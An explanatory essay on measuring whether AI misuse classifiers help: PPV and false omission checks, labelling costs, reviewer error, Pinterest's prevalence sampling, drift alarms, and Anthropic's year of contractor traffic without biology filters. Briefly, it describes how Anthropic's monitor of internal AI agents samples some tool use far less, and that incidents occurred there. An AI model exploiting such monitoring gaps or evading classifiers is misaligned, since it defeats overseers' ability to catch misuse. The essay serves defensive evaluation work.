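Minimising the largest regret is more sensible, and here it leads to choosing the classifier. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* uses regret to choose a cutoff, and the alternatives include flagging everybody and flagging nobody, so a limit on regret also limits how much worse a classifier can do than the better of those two defaults. But this method still ignores how likely each situation is, which matters when the operator has even a rough idea of those likelihoods.

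Expected net benefit uses that information, but it is easy to miscalculate when several rates change together. With fixed error rates, the average base rate was enough. If misuse tends to rise when detection falls, averaging each rate separately gives too high a figure. For example, if the first and third situations are equally likely, multiplying the average base rate by the average detection rate gives 6,825 harmful requests stopped per million, but the true average is 4,450. The operator should calculate net benefit in each situation first, then average the results.

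Some pessimism about detection in particular is justified, because attackers look for the conditions in which a classifier performs worst. By contrast, honest users don't choose their questions to cause false positives, and nobody sets the base rate to make the operator's policy fail. A reasonable compromise is to assume a low detection rate and use best estimates for the rest. If detection fell to 40% with everything else as tested, the classifier would still have a net benefit of 299 per million, so the fear that attackers will adapt would not alone justify switching it off.

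## Checking the two conditions when misuse is rare

To check the two conditions on its own traffic, an operator needs people to read a sample of requests and judge which are harmful. The flagged requests give an estimate of PPV, which must be above t, and the unflagged ones give an estimate of the false omission rate, which must be below t. The second estimate usually takes far more reading, because nearly every unflagged request is harmless.

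Suppose reviewers read 400 random flagged requests from the running example and judge 33 of them harmful. The measured PPV is 8.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 11.4% (by Wilson's method, which suits small percentages). For an operator with a t of 1%, the whole interval is above t, which is enough to conclude that the classifier beats allow-all. Even eight harmful requests out of 100 would be enough, since the interval would run from 4.1% to 15.0%. Reviewers would have to read about 326,000 unflagged requests to find 33 harmful ones.

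### How many unflagged requests to read

Reviewers who find nothing harmful in a sample haven't shown that the false omission rate is zero. If the rate is q, the chance of finding nothing in n requests is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a clean sample of 3,000 puts the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Samples that contain a harmful request or two have to be larger:

| False omission rate to rule out | Labels needed if none is harmful | If one is harmful | If two are harmful |
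|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

An operator with a t of 1% needs only about 300 clean labels. The condition is harder to check at low thresholds, where it is really in doubt. At a t of 0.02%, the classifier in the running example beats block-all, because its false omission rate is 0.01%. A clean sample of 15,000 would be enough to show this, but the reviewers should expect to find one or two misses in a sample that size and have only a 22% chance of finding none. With 100,000 labels, their chance of showing that the classifier beats block-all is still only about 78%. Labeling that many requests at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, and a virologist judging a hard question may need much longer than two minutes.

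There is a shortcut for operators who trust their detection rate, d. For every harmful request the classifier catches, it misses (1 − d)/d others, and the flagged sample already shows how many it catches:

False omission rate = s × PPV × (1 − d)/d ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is the share of requests that the classifier flags. The example's numbers give a false omission rate of 0.01%, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to read unflagged requests. But the estimate depends on an accurate value of d. If the classifier detects 45% of harmful requests instead of 90%, the same flagged sample implies a false omission rate of 0.11%, eleven times higher. Requests from attackers who have learned to avoid the classifier don't appear in the flagged sample, so someone still has to check unflagged requests.

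### Intervals for net benefit

The operator knows the flag rate from its logs, so it can convert an interval for PPV into one for net benefit. If 33 of 400 flagged requests are harmful, the interval for net benefit at a t of 1% is 542 to 1,140 per million requests. At a t of 10%, it is −492 to 165, with a best estimate of −212.

Statisticians have proposed several ways to calculate such intervals, often by resampling the data many times, as well as significance tests for net benefit. The intervals are useful, but an operator shouldn't wait for one to exclude zero before acting, because requests arrive every day and the classifier has to be either on or off. At a t of 10%, it is probably best to allow everything or raise the cutoff, even though the interval includes zero. An operator that waited for significance would keep whichever policy it started with, even one that the evidence counts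 against.

The interval helps in deciding whether to label more requests. If t is 1%, labeling another 1,000 flagged requests would almost certainly not change the decision. If t is 10%, it might, so the labeling is worth doing if enough is at stake.

Very small counts need more care. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged requests and find no misuse, they shouldn't take the measured false omission rate of zero literally, since it would make the classifier better than block-all at any t. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would now expect a rate of about 0.033%, and at a t of 0.02% would block everything. Someone who had good reason to think misuse was very rare would expect a lower rate and keep the classifier. With so few labels, the decision depends mostly on what people believed beforehand.

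### Reviewers' mistakes can outnumber harmful requests

All these calculations assume that the reviewers are right. Suppose they wrongly mark 1% of harmless requests as harmful. In a sample of 30,000 unflagged requests from the running example, they would mark about 300 harmless requests as harmful, along with about three that are harmful. The apparent false omission rate would be 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate, and an operator with a t of 1% would conclude that it should block everything.

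The same reviewer mistakes raise the measured PPV only from 8.3% to 9.2%, but they matter more where PPV is low. In the earlier consumer app example, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the true PPV was 0.9% and the operator did slightly better without the classifier. With these reviewers, the measured PPV would be 1.9%, and the operator would keep the classifier running.

A second reviewer can reduce false findings by checking everything the first marks as harmful. If the second reviewer made independent mistakes at the same rate, the 300 false findings would shrink to three, which is still as many as the real ones. Real reviewers' mistakes aren't independent, because a question that alarms one will often alarm another. A strict second stage can also throw out real cases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, thezvi, 2026) discusses a system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal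 AI agents for misbehaviour. The system's second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it lost most of the true positives.

An operator could instead measure the reviewers' error rate and subtract it. But to measure a 1% error rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the reviewers would have to label about 3.8 million requests that the operator already knew to be harmless.

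### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Correcting a classifier's scores for a new context requires an estimate of the base rate there. The flag rate seems to offer a cheap one. The flag rate is dπ + f(1 − π), where f is the false positive rate. Solving for π gives:

π = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the detection rate is 90% and the classifier flags 1.5% of requests. If the false positive rate is 1.0%, the base rate is 0.5/89, or 0.56%. If the false positive rate is 1.3%, the base rate is 0.2/88.7, or 0.23%. At 1.5% the formula gives zero, and above that a negative number. When misuse is rare, most flags are false positives, so even a small error in the false positive rate can be as large as the difference between the flag rate and the false positive rate, which the formula uses to estimate the base rate.

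In the running example, the flag rate is 1.089%. An operator who estimated f as 1.08% instead of 1.00% would calculate a base rate of 0.01% and a PPV of 0.84%, and would wrongly switch the classifier off if t were 1%. Ruling out an error of that size takes about 60,000 labelled harmless requests from the same context. The operator can decide whether to keep the classifier on with much less labelling by reading 100 flagged requests.

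The flag rate also changes whenever the classifier does. After Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to flag fewer benign requests, using the new flag rate with the old false positive rate in the formula would have made the estimated misuse rate drop sharply, perhaps below zero.

The flag rate gives a dependable upper limit on the base rate. The harmful requests that the classifier catches can't outnumber its flags, so the base rate is at most the flag rate divided by d, the share of harmful requests caught. The newer Constitutional Classifiers system flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic. If it caught at least half of the harmful requests, no more than 0.1% of that traffic was harmful.

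### How Pinterest measures prevalence

Social media companies have more experience looking for rare violations in what their filters let through. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that go to content breaking a given policy. Content that Pinterest has already removed gets no views, so prevalence is close to a false omission rate weighted by each item's views.

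Pinterest doesn't sample at random, because a random sample would contain too few violations. It gives each item a weight:

weight = viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵍ + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, and its engineers choose the exponents v and g. With both at 1, doubling an item's views doubles its chance of entering the sample, and doubling its score has roughly the same effect. The constant gives low-scoring items a chance too. A language model then labels each sampled item, using the item's images and title and the text of the policy. To estimate prevalence, Pinterest divides each item's views by its chance of selection, so if one item was 50 times as likely to be picked as another, each of its views counts a fiftieth as much. Errors in the risk scores therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

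The language model labels more than a million items a day, about a hundred times as many as human reviewers did, at roughly 5% of the cost. On expert-labelled test sets, its accuracy was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5%. In a simulation, sampling by views and risk score gave narrower confidence intervals than sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so an operator that relied on user reports would get a different estimate of prevalence.

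Matching human reviewers isn't enough when violations are rare, because reviewers who wrongly mark 1% of harmless items would also flag more harmless items than real violations. Dobi and colleagues offer an optional correction, which has the same form as the base-rate formula but uses the labeller's error rates instead of the classifier's. They prefer to leave prevalence uncorrected and watch the error rates for changes. A constant false positive rate adds about the same amount to measured prevalence every day, so the uncorrected figures work for tracking trends but not for comparing a level with t. Pinterest keeps its levels confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much of the measured prevalence is labelling error.

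An AI company could sample its unflagged requests in the same way, using a second classifier's scores. Suppose those scores put half of the running example's 100 missed requests per million into the riskiest 1% of unflagged traffic. Reviewers would then find about one harmful request for every 200 they read from that group. The other 50 would be scattered among the remaining 979,000 requests. If reviewers sampled 3,000 of those and found nothing harmful, the rate among them could still be as high as 0.1%. The second classifier may well also miss requests that were disguised well enough to get past the first.

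Unequal weights can also make a labeled sample less informative. If ten items in a sample of 1,000 carry a weight of 100 and the rest carry a weight of 1, the sample is about as informative as 39 equally weighted items. Pinterest's dashboards show this number, called the effective sample size, next to the estimates.

Any such scheme relies on a guess about where the harm is. When Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, it samples 25% of the actions it considers potentially impactful from its common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other tool use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

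Pinterest uses a single daily sample for every breakdown, whether by country, age of content or part of the site. An AI company could similarly use one sample to estimate false omission rates for all its deployment contexts, although a small context such as a biology platform would need extra labels.

### Alarms that don't need labels

Labels take time to collect, so researchers have looked for signs of trouble in the classifier's own output. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm level using streams without shift. The test covered four classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and five types of shift. Each combination ran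 with 20 random seeds and both window lengths, for a total of 800 runs.

In 86.8% of runs, the alarm caught the shift and did not go off in a matching stream that had no shift. With the shorter window, it took about 40 requests on average to catch the shift. The shifts it caught fastest seemed to vary by classifier, but this pattern weakened a great deal when Leong accounted for the runs with no valid detection. On more varied traffic, like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the alarm.

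These shifts were much larger than those expected from real misuse, since the reference traffic was benign and the shifted traffic mostly harmful. Leong also stresses that the test measures whether the method detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy. If the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% and nothing else changes, the two cumulative distributions can differ by at most 0.9 percentage points. With 100 scores in each group, chance alone produces a gap of at least about 19 points in one comparison out of 20. Detecting a 0.9-point gap would take about 46,000 scores in each group, and even then the alarm wouldn't show whether PPV had gone up or down.

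Sandoval and Topcu built an alarm that comes closer to checking the two conditions. They trained small probes on a classifier's internal activations to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong, with one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. The average over "safe" verdicts estimates the false omission rate, and the average over "unsafe" verdicts estimates 1 − PPV. Separate probes did better than a single shared one in all 60 comparisons. Their estimates also change in response to harm the classifier misses, unlike a count of blocked requests.

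To test the alarm on Llama Guard 3, Sandoval and Topcu gradually raised the share of items from one of their ten harm categories from 0% to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but by then the median share of injected items had reached 11.5%, and about 420 had already arrived. That may be soon enough for spam or insults, but it would be far too late for requests about biological weapons, where 11.5% is more than a hundred times any plausible base rate.

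The probes also can't check the second condition directly when misuse is rare, because their estimates differed from the true error rates by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on average, while the false omission rate in the running example is only 0.01%. Such alarms are most useful for deciding when to draw a new sample for people to read.

### 133 million exchanges without a biology classifier

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally been running an allow-all policy. The company pays contractors, through outside vendors, to chat with its models and rate the answers, and uses the results for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block biology requests did not run on any of this traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), about 50,000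 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags.

Anthropic then used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
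| Contractors deliberately testing the safeguards (red-teaming) | 378 |
| Anyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have been dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

This is unusually good evidence about a base rate, because it comes from a period when no biology classifier was in place to discourage misuse. Even if all 62 transcripts had been harmful, the rate would be one for every 2.1 million exchanges. At that rate, a classifier with 90% detection and a 1% false positive rate would have a PPV of about 0.004%. With the same detection rate and a 0.05% false positive rate, the PPV would be about 0.08%. If t for biological weapons were 0.01%, blocking with the 0.05% classifier would be better than allowing everything, but blocking with the 1% classifier would be worse. The comparison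 is rough, because one transcript can contain many exchanges.

The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as harmful. About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Many of those transcripts may have been what a biology classifier should catch, but a request written as a test doesn't contribute to an attack. Counting every flagged transcript as misuse would make the base rate 19 times as high as counting only the 62.

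The review can't show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, because reading flagged transcripts tests only its PPV. Testing its false omission rate would require a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Finding no misuse in 30 of the red-teaming group's 378 transcripts is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with real misuse in as many as 34 of them. That matters because, as The Next Web reports, Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have given them an excuse to ask harmful questions.

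The low rate also doesn't carry over to other contexts. It comes from paid workers doing assigned tasks in mostly short conversations, and presumably few of them knew the classifiers were off. A platform for virologists would have more dangerous questions and more people able to use the answers. Members of the public choose their own questions, and some come to a chatbot to misuse it.

The missing logs are the most worrying part for anyone measuring a false omission rate, because a sample drawn from the classifier's records would have included none of the 133 million exchanges. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind are now more likely, and thezvi agreed that this was the right worry. If a tenth of the harmful requests in the running example arrived by a route that the classifier didn't cover, the true detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%, and the false omission rate would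 almost double, to 0.019%. A sample of unflagged requests therefore has to be drawn from everything that reached the model, including requests the classifier didn't check.

### What an operator would have to publish

Companies already publish some counts. Anthropic, for example, made 2,018 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026 after a classifier flagged images that weren't in any database. Outsiders also need the number of flags to turn a count of confirmed cases into a PPV, and a sample of unflagged content to estimate the false omission rate. The table lists what they would need for each deployment context, with results that an audit of the running example might give.

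| Figure to publish | Invented audit result | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received and requests flagged | 1,000,000 and 10,890 | Flag rate of 1.09% |
| Flagged requests read, and how many were harmful | 400 and 33 | PPV of 5.9% to 11.4% |
| Unflagged requests read, how the operator chose them, and how many were harmful | 30,000 at random, and 3 | False omission rate of 0.002% to 0.029% |
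| Reviewers' error rates on requests with known answers | Under 0.001% of harmless requests marked harmful | Whether label errors could explain the results |
| Share of traffic that bypasses the classifier | None | Whether the sample covers everything |
| Definition of "harmful", and what a flag triggers | Contributes to real harm; refusal | Which t applies |

The fourth row's requirement is the hardest to meet. No single reviewer is that accurate, so the operator would need several experts to agree before counting a request as harmful, and would have to check that requiring agreement doesn't discard requests that really are harmful.

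With these figures, outsiders could conclude that the classifier beats both allowing everything and blocking everything at any t from about 0.03% to 5.9%, without knowing the operator's t. Neither rate is public for Fable 5's biology classifier. Outsiders would need only the figures in the first two rows to tell whether its interventions do more good than allowing everything.

Attackers would learn little from published totals about which requests get through, but a company may be reluctant to reveal how much misuse it sees. If so, it could let an independent auditor read the samples and publish only the two intervals. An auditor would also make the labels more trustworthy, because a company that decides which requests were harmful can make either rate look better than it is.
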